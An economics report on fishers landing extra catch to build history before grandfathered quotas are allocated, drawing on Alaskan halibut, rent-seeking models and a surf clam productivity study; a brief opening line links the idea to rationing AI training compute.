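# Speculative fishing for catch history before quotas are allocated, and what it implies for AI compute allowances

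## How past landings are turned into fishing quota

Speculative fishing means fishing, or entering a fishery, to gain a larger share of a future quota rather than for the value of the fish. It arises because governments usually divide a fishery by adding up what each boat landed in certain past years and giving its owner a proportional share of future catches for free. Anyone who expects this has a reason to land more fish before those years end. American fishery managers have struggled with the problem since the late 1970s. It could also arise wherever else a government allocates something scarce by past use, such as in a scheme to ration the computing power that AI developers use to train models.

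The Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska is a good example of how this happens. Until 1995 anyone could join. Hartley and Fina explain in *Allocation of Individual Vessel Quota in the Alaskan Pacific Halibut and Sablefish* that permits cost a nominal fee and managers did not limit their number. A skiff was enough to catch halibut close to shore, and vessels from the salmon and crab fisheries could switch over cheaply. Between 1984 and 1990 an average of 3,275 vessel owners took part, and they earned less than a quarter of their revenue from halibut.

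In December 1991 the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, the regional body that proposes fishing rules for federal waters off Alaska, voted to replace open access to the halibut fishery with individual quotas. A boat owner who had landed any halibut in 1988, 1989 or 1990 would qualify. The owner would then pick the best five years from 1984 to 1990 and receive one unit of quota for each pound landed in them. A pound of halibut landed in 1989 could therefore bring in both its price at the dock and a small claim on the catch of every later year. Nobody fishing in 1989 knew the formula, but the council had discussed limits on entry on and off since 1978, so fishers could easily have guessed that a record of landings might be valuable.

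### Open access, catch limits and quota shares

A fishery is under open access when anyone may fish in it. Managers can still limit fishing by setting a total allowable catch (TAC), the weight of a species that the whole fishery may land in a year. They close the season when the boats together have landed that much. Many fisheries also cap the number of permits, but Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Some Facts About Catch Shares* points out that such a permit only lets its holder take part and does not guarantee any amount of fish.

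A TAC alone therefore leaves boats racing each other for fish. If one crew leaves fish uncaught, another will catch them before the season ends. Owners respond with bigger boats and more gear, the fleet reaches the TAC sooner, and managers shorten the season again. The halibut season off Kodiak lasted about 150 days in 1970 (Pautzke and Oliver 1997, *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut Longline*). By the late 1980s, the first opening in some Alaskan areas lasted 24 hours.

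The results were bad for nearly everyone. Crews went out whatever the weather. They set more lines than they could haul and abandoned the rest when time ran out. The halibut commission estimated that this lost gear killed almost 2 million pounds of halibut in 1990. Most of the catch was frozen because it all arrived at once. Pautzke and Oliver recall that in the off season, Anchorage supermarkets sold frozen Alaskan halibut for $4.99 a pound and fresh halibut from Canada, which already had individual quotas, for $10.99.

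An individual fishing quota (IFQ) takes away the reason to race. It is a right to land a stated share of the TAC, and the holder can use it at any time in a long season. The holder's percentage is the quota share, and the yearly tonnage follows from it:

2% quota share × 10,000-tonne TAC = 200 tonnes

If managers cut the TAC to 8,000 tonnes the next year, the same holder may land 160 tonnes, because the share is a fixed percentage of a TAC that changes with the stock. Many countries call a share that can be sold an individual transferable quota, but the two terms are close enough that this report uses IFQ for both. "Catch share" is a looser term that also covers schemes giving quota to groups.

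The percentage is usually based on catch history, the recorded landings of a vessel, permit or person that count towards an allocation. As an invented example under the Alaskan formula, suppose that the best five years of all the owners in one area add up to 100 million pounds, and that the TAC is now 20 million pounds. An owner who landed 10,000 pounds in each of five years has 50,000 of the 100 million pounds, or 0.05%, and may land 10,000 pounds a year. An owner who landed 10,000 pounds in only one year has 0.01% and may land 2,000 pounds, a fifth of that year's catch, every year for as long as the programme lasts.

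Giving out rights for free, in proportion to past use, is called grandfathering. The word comes from late nineteenth-century voting laws in the American South, which exempted men from literacy tests and poll taxes if their grandfathers had voted.

### How often governments allocate by history

The standard count is in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham 2013), which records how governments first allocated shares in 158 large fisheries with transferable quotas, all in programmes adopted by 2004. Governments allocated all or nearly all of the shares by historical catch in 54% of these fisheries, used a mixture of methods in 37%, gave equal shares in 6% and relied on auctions alone in 3%. Counting the mixtures, they allocated at least part of the total allowable catch by history in 91% of the fisheries and auctioned at least part in 30%. The journal version (Lynham 2014) has the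 same figures.

These percentages deserve some caution. The country table in the working paper lists 154 fisheries that used history, which would be 97% of 158 rather than 91%. Lynham also counts fisheries rather than governments, so a few countries weigh heavily in the total. New Zealand alone supplies 61 of the 154. Neither point changes the overall picture much. There seems to be no newer worldwide count, and economists writing in 2022 still relied on this one. For the United States, *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 catch-share programmes and describes historical catch as the typical basis for the first allocation.

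### The case for grandfathering

Governments probably give fishermen free quota mainly to win their consent. A quota programme takes away a freedom that fishermen already have, and they are the people best placed to block it, whether in council meetings, in the legislature or in court. Shotton (2001), in *Case studies on the allocation of transferable quota rights in fisheries*, drew on 23 national and regional histories and observed that opposition tends to weaken or disappear once fishermen think their share is fair, or at least learn what they will get.

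Estonia and Russia both tried auctioning quota and later stopped. Estonia allocated 90% of its quota by history and auctioned the other 10%, but stopped repeating the auctions under pressure from the industry. Russia auctioned quota in its Far East from 2001 to 2003. This raised substantial income for the state, but the industry's profits fell and its debts grew, and the government ended the auctions in 2004. Chile's auctions have lasted, though Lynham notes that Chile has not used them for later programmes. He reports that governments later revised 52% of the allocations that involved an auction and 41% of those that involved history. This is weaker evidence against auctions than it seems, because 19 of the 25 revised auctions were Estonian or Russian, and those fisheries are also counted in the figure for history.

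Allocation by history also protects past investment. Owners who bought boats and spent years learning the grounds did so on the understanding that the fishery was open, and allocation by history lets them carry on at roughly the old scale. An auction would make them pay to keep fishing, perhaps against bidders with much more money. The Alaskan council wanted to keep a fleet of small boats, and Hartley and Fina suggest that a sale might have let corporations, banks or the owners of large industrial vessels take a large part of the quota.

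Some of the reasons are practical. Vessel owners had long been required to report their catch, so the fisheries service already held most of the data and the first allocation was largely book-keeping. About 9,000 people applied and only 179 appealed. American law at the time also forbade charging for the first issue of quota. It now allows auctions if they meet the statutory test of fairness.

### The case against

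The first holders of quota get a windfall. A quota share has a market price because it carries a claim on future profits, and a person who received it free can sell it at that price. The buyer must then earn the price back from the same fish. *Considerations for a National Policy on Individual Fishing Quotas*, a 1999 National Academies study requested by Congress, names this windfall as one of the main causes of controversy over first allocations. The committee thought an auction could be expected to capture the gain for the public.

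A free allocation of quota may be hard to reverse later. *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries* (Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues, 2024) examines the idea that resale gradually prevents reform. As the original recipients sell, the quota passes to people who paid full price, so the losses from a reallocation would fall on them and not on the people who got the windfall. The paper treats this as a hypothesis to test, but if it is correct, a mistake in the first allocation gets harder to fix every year.

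Allocating quota by catch history can also exclude people who worked in the fishery. The Alaskan programme gave quota to vessel owners and leaseholders but none to crew, partly because crew members had no official landing records and partly because the council wanted to reward those who had risked money. The council tried to spread the windfall widely among owners. Its analysts projected that 5,484 halibut vessel owners would receive shares, although no more than 3,883 had fished in any one year from 1985 to 1990. As a result, many quotas were tiny. In a survey of sablefish quota holders that Hartley and Fina cite, 20% said their quota was too small to fish economically.

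Grandfathering rewards the people who fished hardest, and this is the most important objection to it where speculative fishing is concerned. A fishery usually gets quotas because it has too many boats for its fish, and the boats that fished hardest receive the biggest shares. This is only a question of fairness if they did so before anyone thought of quotas, but if they did so because they expected quotas, the allocation rule itself added to the overfishing. Speculative fishing also weakens the argument from investment, because an owner who bought a second boat to catch halibut and one who bought it to collect catch history have both put money at risk, and their landing records may look exactly alike.

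*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) models an unregulated first period followed by a second period with a quota market. In the model, firms that expect quota to be grandfathered extract more in the first period than they would with no prospect of regulation at all. How much more depends on what the extra catch history is worth to them. Economists had a respectable reason for being slow to take this incentive seriously. Ronald Coase's work on property rights is the usual basis for saying that the first allocation affects who gets rich but not efficiency, because free and costless trading moves rights to whoever can use them most profitably. Costello and Grainger accept that argument for the period after trading begins, but the extra extraction happens before then.

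The model's result follows from its assumption that firms look ahead and maximise profit, so it cannot show how strongly real fishermen respond. It does show that the rush can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest. The pattern is not unique to fishing. Costello and Grainger point to the European Union's carbon market, which was announced in 2001 and opened in 2005. Its permits were based on emissions from 2001 to 2004, so a firm that cut its emissions in those years also reduced its own allocation.

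### The years between first discussion and first quota

The American rule-making process leaves plenty of time for speculative fishing. A regional council can only recommend a quota programme, which the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Marine Fisheries Service, must approve. The law requires economic and environmental analysis and public comment before that approval. Halibut and sablefish went through this process as a single programme. Most of the dates are in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal of regulations.

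| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Council asks the industry for views on limiting access to sablefish | 1987 |
| Council rejects continued open access for sablefish | December 1988 |
| Last year whose landings count | 1990 |
| Council votes for IFQs in both fisheries | 8 December 1991 |
| Government publishes the proposed rule | 3 December 1992 |
| Secretary of Commerce approves the programme | 29 January 1993 |
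| Government publishes the final rule | 9 November 1993 |
| First season under quota opens | March 1995 |

That is about eight years from first discussion to first quota, and more than three from the council's vote. For halibut, efforts to limit entry began earlier. In November 1978 the council adopted a cut-off date for credit under any future limit on entry, and in 1982 it voted for a moratorium on new boats. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the White House, objected in June 1983, and the moratorium did not go ahead. In its letter, the office acknowledged that speculators had been entering the fishery since 1978 because the council was considering limits.

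Pautzke and Oliver, who were the council's executive director and deputy director, write that the effective way to stop a rush would be to close the fishery without warning, but the law does not permit this. The council has to study the closure in public, and while it does, "effort pours in to establish a fishing history". Policy makers dislike retroactive cut-off dates, so they keep moving the date forward, and the latecomers' catch then counts toward quota.

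This is testimony from two well-placed officials, not a count of speculative boats. New boats also entered the halibut fishery because prices rose in the 1970s, Alaska limited entry to its salmon fisheries, and crab stocks declined in the 1980s. The number of halibut owners rose from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990, but nobody can tell from those totals how many entered to build catch history.

The council tried to break the pattern by ignoring landings after 1990, and that decision held. Even so, Hartley and Fina report that people who would receive no initial quota landed more than 17% of the halibut and more than 25% of the sablefish from 1991 to 1994. Some of them presumably just wanted the fish. Others may have been betting that the date would move again, which was still possible until the Secretary gave approval in January 1993.

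## What an extra tonne of catch history is worth

Simple algebra shows when it makes sense to bet that this year's landings will count toward future quota. The figures below are invented, but the method works for any fishery where owners expect quota in proportion to past landings.

Let h be one owner's landings over the qualifying period, meaning the years that count, and let H be the whole fleet's landings over the same years. The owner's share is s = h/H. One more tonne adds to both h and H, so the share rises by slightly less than 1/H:

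change in share = (1 − s) / H

The factor (1 − s) accounts for the extra tonne also increasing the total, which dilutes the owner's existing history. This dilution has little effect on a small boat's gain, but it halves the gain for a company with half the landings.

If the fleet landed roughly the TAC in each of n qualifying years, H is about n times the TAC, so an extra tonne of history yields about (1 − s)/n tonnes of quota every year. With five qualifying years and a 2% share, that is 0.196 tonnes a year.

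Suppose a tonne of quota earns a profit of v dollars a year for ever. A permanent yearly income is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate r, the rate at which the owner marks down future money. If p is the chance that this year's landings will count, then:

value of an extra tonne = p × v × (1 − s) / (r × n)

With v = $1,000, r = 8%, n = 5, s = 2% and p = 1, the extra tonne brings in $196 a year, which is worth $2,450 today. If the tonne costs $300 more to catch than it sells for, an owner can still expect to profit from catching it as long as p, the chance that the year will count, is above about 12% ($300 ÷ $2,450).

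The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions, though it stays fairly low throughout:

| Change to the example | Value if the year counts | Speculation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,450 | 12% |
| Quota earns $500 a year | $1,225 | 24% |
| Discount rate is 15% | $1,307 | 23% |
| Ten years count | $1,225 | 24% |
| Owner has half of all landings | $1,250 | 24% |
| Quota income starts after six years instead of one | $1,667 | 18% |

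The last row is roughly the position of someone who landed halibut in 1989 and had to wait until 1995 to use the quota.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much speculative fishing an owner will do. In Costello and Grainger's model, a firm keeps expanding until the loss on its last unit equals the discounted value of the extra allocation, multiplied by the chance that the market is created. The first speculative tonne might lose $300, but later ones lose more as the boat goes out in worse weather or fishes poorer grounds. If p is 50%, the owner in the example should stop only when the last tonne loses $1,225.

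### Where the yearly profit comes from

Quota could earn $1,000 a tonne in a fishery where boats barely break even, because the quota programme itself creates most of the profit. Lee Anderson's chapter in Pikitch, Huppert and Sissenwine's *Global Trends* (1997) defines the yearly price of quota as what processors will pay for a tonne of raw fish, less what a boat must receive to catch it. The race for fish under a TAC closes this gap, because owners keep spending until the highest-cost boat still fishing only just breaks even.

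Individual quotas restore the gap between the price of fish and the cost of catching it. Suppose a tonne of fish sells for $2,000 and costs the marginal boat $2,000 to catch. Once quotas end the race to fish, the cost might fall to $1,400, and fresher fish might sell for $2,400. Each tonne of quota would then bring in a profit of $1,000 a year. Some of this gain can come quickly, as it did when owners in the surf clam fishery retired their worst boats. But Lee Anderson thinks the full gain could take as long as a decade, because owners have to replace vessels and find new buyers.

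So speculators have to guess v before anyone has seen it, and they could easily be wrong by a lot. In the New Zealand abalone fishery, quota sold for about NZ$33,000 a tonne in 1988 and NZ$320,000 in 1993. But the National Academies committee noted that quota could be worth nothing at first if the stock is badly depleted or people are very pessimistic about the fishery.

Speculators don't need to be good at fishing if they can sell or lease the quota, because their catch history is then worth whatever an efficient operator will pay for the quota it earns. This attracts people who would never have entered the fishery just to fish. Costello and Grainger find that the promise of quota draws in the least productive entrants, but that the extra fishing by everyone else depletes the stock and makes entry less profitable for them.

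### What a control date does to the odds

A control date is an announced date after which landings may not count. It is meant to lower p in the formula. Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* recommends basing allocations on a period before the government announces its plan, which would make p zero for any landings after the announcement.

A control date can fail to stop the rush even when most people believe in it, because p has to fall below the threshold. In the example, if fishermen are certain that quotas are coming and give the control date an 85% chance of holding, p is still 15%. An extra tonne is then worth about $368 and costs $300.

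An announcement can also raise p, because it makes quotas seem more likely. The value of p is the chance that there will be a quota programme multiplied by the chance that this year's landings will count if there is one. Suppose fishermen initially put these at 20% and 90%, so p is 18%. The council then announces a control date. Fishermen now think quotas are 80% likely, but see only a 20% chance that the date will slip and the latest landings will count. That lowers p only to 16%, so speculation is still profitable. With quotas 80% likely, the council would have to reduce the chance of the date slipping to about 15% to stop the rush.

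Doubt that the council will keep a control date may also be self-reinforcing. The more people ignore the date, the more voters and permit holders will want the council to move it, and the more likely it is that ignoring it was the right choice. Each owner therefore has good reason to do what they expect most other owners to do.

Costello and Grainger doubt that backdating works well even when a government sticks to it. Quota and permit markets are now so common that users of almost any unregulated resource will have wondered whether one is coming, so there may be no "clean" years left to use. They add that many industries have no measurements from the years before regulation. Both seem like good reasons to expect some speculation before any control date, but not much of a reason to let it continue afterwards.

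### When every boat does the same

The calculation so far covers one owner. Now suppose a fishery has 50 identical boats and a TAC of 10,000 tonnes, which nobody enforces until quotas begin. Each boat normally lands 200 tonnes a year, but in each of the five qualifying years it lands 250 and loses $300 on every extra tonne.

Each boat's history rises from 1,000 to 1,250 tonnes and the fleet's from 50,000 to 62,500, so every share is still 2%. The owners have spent $3.75 million and nobody has gained any quota.

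Holding back alone would still have been a mistake for any owner. An owner who kept to 200 tonnes a year while the other 49 expanded would finish with 1.6% of the landings and receive 161 tonnes of quota a year instead of 200. The owner would avoid $75,000 in fishing losses but give up quota worth about $490,000. Each owner is better off joining the rush whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

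Fishing for catch history can also deplete the fish stock. Costello and Grainger simulated a future quota market on the high seas, using satellite tracking of 4,898 fishing firms that target tuna, sharks and similar species. When firms expected quota in proportion to past catch, fish stocks fell well below the level they would have reached with no regulation. After the market began, the stock took years to return to that level. The high seas market is hypothetical, so the result only illustrates what could happen.

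If managers enforce a TAC during the qualifying years, the rush shortens the season instead. A fleet that fishes 25% faster turns a 100-day season into an 80-day one. One boat's extra tonne now comes out of another boat's catch, so H does not change and the (1 − s) drops out of the formula. The extra tonne is worth $2,500 instead of $2,450, and owners spend the money on engines, gear and crew. The stock may be fine if managers close the season on time, but the race is worse than it would be for the price of fish alone, because owners will accept a loss on each tonne in return for the history.

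### The rent-seeking contest

Economists call spending money to capture a gain rather than to produce anything rent-seeking. *Rent-Seeking and Quota Regulation of a Renewable Resource* (Bergland, Clark and Pedersen, 2001) traces the formal analysis to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 described people "grabbing" shares according to their relative capacity to grab. The usual modern version is a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock.

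In that model N contestants compete for a prize worth V. Each spends some amount x and receives a fraction x/X of the prize, where X is everyone's spending added together. A contestant chooses x to maximise:

V × x/X − x

The best choice is where one more dollar of spending brings back exactly one dollar of prize, which gives V(X − x)/X² = 1. If the contestants are identical, X = Nx, and total spending works out as:

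X = V × (N − 1)/N

Two contestants therefore spend half the prize's value between them, ten spend 90% of it, and fifty spend 98%. Somebody still gets the prize, but when there are many contestants, the group spends nearly its full value competing for it.

The 50 boats are competing for the value of all the quota. A TAC of 10,000 tonnes that earns $1,000 a tonne each year forever is worth $125 million at a discount rate of 8%. The contest result implies that owners who are sure the years will count would spend a total of $122.5 million competing for it. This agrees with the earlier formula, since $122.5 million spread over 50,000 tonnes of history is $2,450 a tonne.

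Real fleets probably waste much less than this. Most of the 50,000 tonnes would have been worth catching anyway, but the model treats every tonne as speculative and every dollar as waste. It also assumes that contestants are identical, are indifferent to risk, know the size of the prize and choose their spending at the same time. Differences between contestants reduce the waste. In a two-boat contest, if one boat pays twice as much as the other for the same fishing power, total spending falls from 50% of the prize to 44%. Uncertainty about the years matters more. If p is 30%, the expected prize is $37.5 million and spending should fall in proportion.

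I would treat 98% as an upper limit and trust the direction of the result more than its size. The more boats there are, and the more alike they are, the less of the gain from quotas is left by the time the government allocates them.

*Rent-Seeking in Natural Resource Quota Allocations* (Boyce, 1998) studies another way to compete for quota, in which user groups spend money to influence a political body with discretion over the allocation. A firm control date could shift some spending from fishing to lobbying over the date, which is presumably better for fish stocks but still wasteful.

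### How the size of the user changes the result

Bergland and colleagues built a model of the years before quotas that also accounts for the fish stock. Two countries fish freely in the first period. In the second, they share a total quota in proportion to their first-period catches, and that quota must be small enough to leave a required stock at the end. Catching more in the first period therefore gives a country a larger share of a smaller total quota.

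They find that both countries always catch more in the first period under the quota scheme than they would without one if they took responsibility for leaving the required stock. Whether they also catch more than countries that ignore the future stock altogether depends on the total quota to be shared. They do so only if catching more now raises a country's own later quota.

Suppose the first-period catch and the later quota are about the same size, and each extra tonne caught now reduces the later quota by 1.2 tonnes. For each extra tonne it catches, a country with half the catch gains about 0.5 tonnes from its larger share and loses 0.6 tonnes from the smaller total, so it ends up with less quota. A boat with 2% of the catch gains 0.98 tonnes and loses 0.024. Concern for the stock might therefore restrain a large country or company, but it will hardly restrain a small boat.

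In the model, a country may respond to a rival's rush for catch history by fishing either more or less. The rival's extra catch threatens the country's share of the quota, but it also leaves fewer fish and makes them more expensive to catch, and either effect can be larger.

There is some evidence that a country's catches just before quotas begin help determine its quota. Bergland and colleagues cite a study by Arild Underdal of 11 fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. In about three-fifths of cases, a country's share in the first year of quotas was within two percentage points of its share in the last year of free fishing. A government looking at that record would reasonably put a high p on its recent catches. This does not show that governments fished harder to gain quota, and Bergland and colleagues say it is an open question how much of the overfishing in international waters comes from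 this motive.

### First possession and races for land

The same problem is much older than fishing quotas. Under a rule of first possession, a resource belongs to whoever takes it first. *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (Terry Anderson, Arnason and Libecap, 2010) treats grandfathering as a form of this rule, and it is often compared with land claims. Libecap looked to property rights on the western American frontier for lessons about tuna in *Rights-Based Management of Tuna Fisheries* (2006).

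If nobody can farm a piece of land at a profit before 1890, but the first settler may keep it for ever, someone will settle it in 1889 and accept a year of losses to get the title. So someone else will settle it in 1888 to get there first. If the settlers are all alike, the date of settlement moves back until the early losses equal the whole value of the land. The cost of becoming the owner then cancels the gain from ownership, which economists call rent dissipation. Costello and Grainger cite work by Allen and Leonard on American homesteading, which found that settlers' spending to settle sooner could use up the value of the land.

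Dean Lueck, who worked out much of the modern theory in the 1990s, showed that the loss is smaller when claimants differ. A settler who can farm at much lower cost than anyone else only has to arrive slightly before the second-best settler would, so he keeps the rest of the value. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues point out that skilled fishers earn a profit even under open access, where only the marginal boat earns nothing.

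Homesteading gave the first settler the whole plot, so settlers competed to be early. Grandfathering instead divides fishing quota in proportion to landings, so boats compete on volume, and a latecomer who fishes hard enough can still win a share. The closing date therefore matters much more for fishing quota than it did for land.

### The argument that free quota is efficient

Anderson and colleagues think economists have been too hard on grandfathering. They argue that fishers create much of the profit from a fishery by finding fish, improving gear and developing markets, and that fishers do more of this if they keep the proceeds. Critics tend to treat the profit as fixed by nature, so that the state can auction it off without changing its size.

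Anderson and colleagues' formal model compares a company that receives quota free with one that has to buy it at a single auction. In a competitive auction, the buyer pays about what the quota is worth, which leaves it with less wealth than the company that got quota free. Lenders charge poorer companies more, so the buyer invests less in research and new methods, and the fishery's future profits are lower. The effect should be strongest for small companies that only fish, because they have the least to offer as collateral. Anderson and colleagues add that owners who keep the gains have a reason to work together.

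The two examples from Anderson and colleagues suggest that secure rights are valuable, but neither allows a comparison of free rights with auctioned ones. After New Zealand introduced quotas for abalone, divers invested in better boats, market research and aquaculture. In Alaska's Chignik salmon fishery, a cooperative that ran from 2002 to 2004 used only about a quarter of its members' permits and lengthened the season by 48%. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they lack comparable fisheries that allocated rights differently.

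The bigger problem is that their comparison begins on the day of the allocation, so it leaves out what owners spent to qualify. An owner who lost $2,000 a tonne building history worth $2,450 a tonne has kept only $450 of the gain, and a lender will see a company not much richer than one that bought its quota. If the rush for history is intense, grandfathering loses the advantage that Anderson and colleagues claim for it.

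Their argument seems strongest for free quota based on catches from years before anyone expected quotas. Owners would then keep the quota's value without having spent it on a race to build catch history. I don't think the two sides conflict much, because one is about investment after the allocation and the other is about waste before it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that owners can cover the losses until quotas are allocated. Landing 50 speculative tonnes a year at a loss of $300 a tonne costs $15,000 a year, and the return may be several years away. A bank may not lend against catch history that might never count. This should favour companies with cash or profits from other fisheries, so a rush may be smaller than the formula implies and more concentrated among large owners.

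The formula also assumes that owners care only about the average result. At p = 12% the bet fails about seven times out of eight, so a cautious owner would want better odds. But caution can have the opposite effect on an owner already in the fishery. Lee Anderson explains that if a vessel has no other use and the fleet is too large, an owner who gets no quota may lose most of the vessel's value as well. Extra landings are a kind of insurance against that loss, so a cautious owner might well fish more than the formula predicts.

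Owners seldom know the allocation formula when they have to decide how much to fish. The council might average the years, drop the worst ones, or give weight to vessel size. Bergland and colleagues expect this uncertainty to reduce speculation, especially if the government uses unknown past years or counts inputs as well as catch, because a single year of heavy fishing then earns less quota. This is plausible for a small change in landings, but may be less true under a rule with a minimum catch, where an owner just short of the minimum could gain a great deal from a few more tonnes.

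Finally, the example keeps the loss at $300 a tonne however many boats join in. In practice, the extra fish from a rush can lower the price of an owner's whole catch, including what the boat would have landed anyway. If the price falls by $100 a tonne, a boat that lands 200 ordinary tonnes and 50 speculative ones loses another $25,000 that year. The owner can't avoid much of that loss by staying out, because the other boats cause nearly all of the fall in price.

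## Telling a rush for history from ordinary fishing

Even where speculative fishing would be profitable, owners may not be doing it. Landings also rise before quotas are allocated for ordinary reasons, such as a better price, cheaper fuel or a large generation of young fish growing to market size. An analyst cannot tell the motive from landing records alone and has to find fishing that would not have been worth doing if the landings earned no quota.

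### Signs of a rush

A latent permit is a valid fishing permit that nobody is using. Its owner can build catch history cheaply because they already have a boat and the right to fish. If many idle boats return when prices and stocks have hardly changed, their owners are probably fishing partly to build history.

Boats that keep fishing at a loss are more direct evidence of a rush for history, but only if the catch doesn't cover running costs such as fuel, gear and crew. If it does, an owner who has already paid for a boat is better off fishing than staying in port, even if the catch will never cover the price of the boat. Fishing firms seldom disclose their costs, so analysts can rarely check this. Some owners also accept a season of losses to keep a crew or a buyer.

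Timing also helps tell the two apart. Speculative fishing should begin when owners start to expect quotas and stop when landings no longer count toward catch history, whereas there is no reason to expect fish prices to follow a council's schedule. But councils tend to discuss quotas because a fishery is already growing too fast, so growth and quota talks would coincide even if nobody was speculating.

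A comparison fishery can help separate a rush for history from ordinary changes in fishing. Ideally, it has similar boats, costs and markets, but nobody there expects quotas. The analyst measures how much fishing changed in each fishery and subtracts the comparison fishery's change from the other's, a method called difference-in-differences. This works only if fishing would have changed by the same amount in both fisheries had nobody expected quotas.

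Comparing an area with nearby waters can show that an apparent rush is ordinary fishing. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found an example off New England. President Obama created a protected area there on 15 September 2016, and tuna boats could keep fishing in it until 14 November. Several boats came during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. Activity also rose in the surrounding waters, because tuna fishing was good that autumn.

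### The surf clam and quahog fisheries

Sylvia Brandt, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, used a comparison of this kind in a 2005 article on surf clams and ocean quahogs. Boats dredge both clams from the seabed off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Quahogs live in deeper water, so catching them takes larger boats. In 1990 the two fisheries became the country's first federal marine fisheries to adopt IFQs.

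According to Brandt, managers had issued no new surf clam licences since 1979. They also limited each boat's dredging hours, and Brandt's doctoral dissertation, *Coase and the Clams* (2001), reports that the weekly surf clam allowance fell from 36 hours in 1979 to 6 in 1984. Many boats therefore fished little, and the National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) describes a large "ghost fleet" of mostly unused fishing capacity.

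Talks on individual quotas began in about 1985 and concerned only surf clams. Harvesters later testified in court that they had not expected quotas for quahogs. The regional council circulated a discussion paper in 1986 and approved a formula in 1988. It was clear from the beginning that surf clam quota would depend in some way on past landings. Quota would also attach to the boat rather than its owner, so a boat that stayed in port would earn no catch history. Brandt recommends allocating quota to firms instead, which would weaken the reason to send out a boat just to qualify it.

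Owners who expected the talks to matter were right. The surf clam formula took each boat's landings from 1979 to 1988, dropped its two worst years and counted 1985 to 1988 twice, so a bushel landed during the talks earned twice as much credit as one landed before them. Catch determined 80% of the allocation, and boat size determined the other 20%.

Brandt compared the years before the talks with the years of the talks and the first years under quotas:

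| | 1980–84 | 1985–89 (talks) | 1990–95 (IFQs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median active surf clam boats | 119 | 138 | 56 |
| Surf clam productivity, mean (standard deviation) | 1.071 (0.180) | 1.012 (0.066) | 1.102 (0.076) |
| Quahog productivity, mean (standard deviation) | 1.022 (0.085) | 1.009 (0.057) | 1.046 (0.060) |

The number of active surf clam boats peaked at 144 in 1986. The National Research Council puts the number of permitted boats at about 140 throughout the licence freeze, so nearly every idle boat must have gone back to work. (The yearly counts in the dissertation give medians of 135 and 54 for the two later periods, a small difference from the article.)

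The returning boats were mostly large. Between 1985 and 1986 the combined clam fleet grew by only 10 boats, but its total tonnage rose by 21%. Processing companies, which could not be sure the council would give them quota as processors, raised their average holding from 6.9 boats in 1983 to 8.3 in 1989. After quotas began in October 1990, the fleet shrank from 131 boats that year to 77 in 1991.

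### What happened to productivity

Brandt also asked whether the extra boats made the fleet less productive. Total factor productivity is output divided by all the inputs together, which here means boats, gear, fuel and labour. These come in different units, so Brandt combined them with a Törnqvist index, which weights the growth of each input by its share of total cost:

growth in productivity = growth in output − sum of (cost share × growth in each input)

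Growth here means the change in the logarithm, and the cost share is the average of this year's and last year's. *A Tale of Two Clams* (2003), the conference version of the study, also divides output by the abundance of clams, so that a fleet does not look more productive just because there are more clams to catch. Boats made up about half of costs in the surf clam fishery, so if a fleet grew by 16%, as the median fleet did during the talks, and landed the same amount with no change in its other inputs, its productivity would fall by about 7%.

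Brandt reports that average productivity in surf clams fell by 5.5% during the talks and rose by 8.9% after quotas began. In quahogs it fell by 1.2% and then rose by 3.7%. Brandt attributes the surf clam pattern to owners who brought idle boats back to build catch history and retired them once they had their quota.

When owners fish to build catch history, a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the benefit of quotas. Suppose an owner lands 10,000 bushels with one boat, activates a second to build history, and lays it up again after receiving quota. Productivity falls and then returns to its original level. An analyst who compares only the last year before quotas with the first year after them will credit quotas with the whole recovery. In Brandt's figures, surf clam productivity was 8.9% higher under quotas than during the talks, but only 2.8% higher than before the talks, so using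 the earlier baseline removes about two-thirds of the apparent gain.

The same problem affects estimates of cost savings. In a 1998 study discussed in the dissertation, Quinn Weninger compared the 128 boats that fished in 1989 with an ideal fleet of 21 to 25 and projected savings of $12.8 million a year. Brandt objects that anticipation of quotas had already enlarged the 1989 fleet. The ideal fleet size was also optimistic, since 42 boats were still working in 1999.

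The 2.8% gain doesn't isolate the effect of the quotas either. Quahogs gained 2.4% over the same period, but they came under quotas at the same time, so they can serve as a comparison for the talks but not for the quotas.

### How well the clam study holds up

The productivity figures are very noisy. Each average rests on five or six years, and the standard deviation for surf clams before the talks is 0.180, about three times the fall of 0.059 that Brandt wants to explain. If the years are independent, the standard error of that fall is about 0.086. The difference between the two fisheries is even less certain. Chance could easily have produced the whole pattern.

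The index also seems to measure annual growth in productivity rather than its level. The published "levels" are probably averages of each year's productivity divided by the previous year's, which is how the 2003 paper's formula defines the index. Brandt separately reports that surf clam productivity grew by an average of 7.2% a year in 1981–84, 1.0% in 1985–89 and 9.5% in 1990–95. Six years of 9.5% growth would raise productivity by more than 70%, which is inconsistent with a level that averaged 1.10 and hardly varied. But an average ratio of 1.102 means growth of roughly 10% a year, and the other five averages match their growth rates about as closely.

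If that is right, surf clam productivity kept growing during the talks, but at 1% a year instead of 7%. Brandt's warning about baselines would still apply, because growth under quotas looks much more impressive compared with 1% than with 7%. But the 5.5% and 8.9% would be changes in the rate of growth, not in how much the fleet caught for its effort.

An earlier index for surf clams in the dissertation did fall, from an average of 0.84 in 1980–84 to 0.69 in 1985–90, and then recovered to 0.85. Most of the fall came in 1985, and about two-thirds of that year's drop was on the output side. Boats landed only 2% fewer clams in 1985, so the output figure probably fell because scientists had raised their estimate of the stock. Extra boats can explain only about the remaining third of that year's drop.

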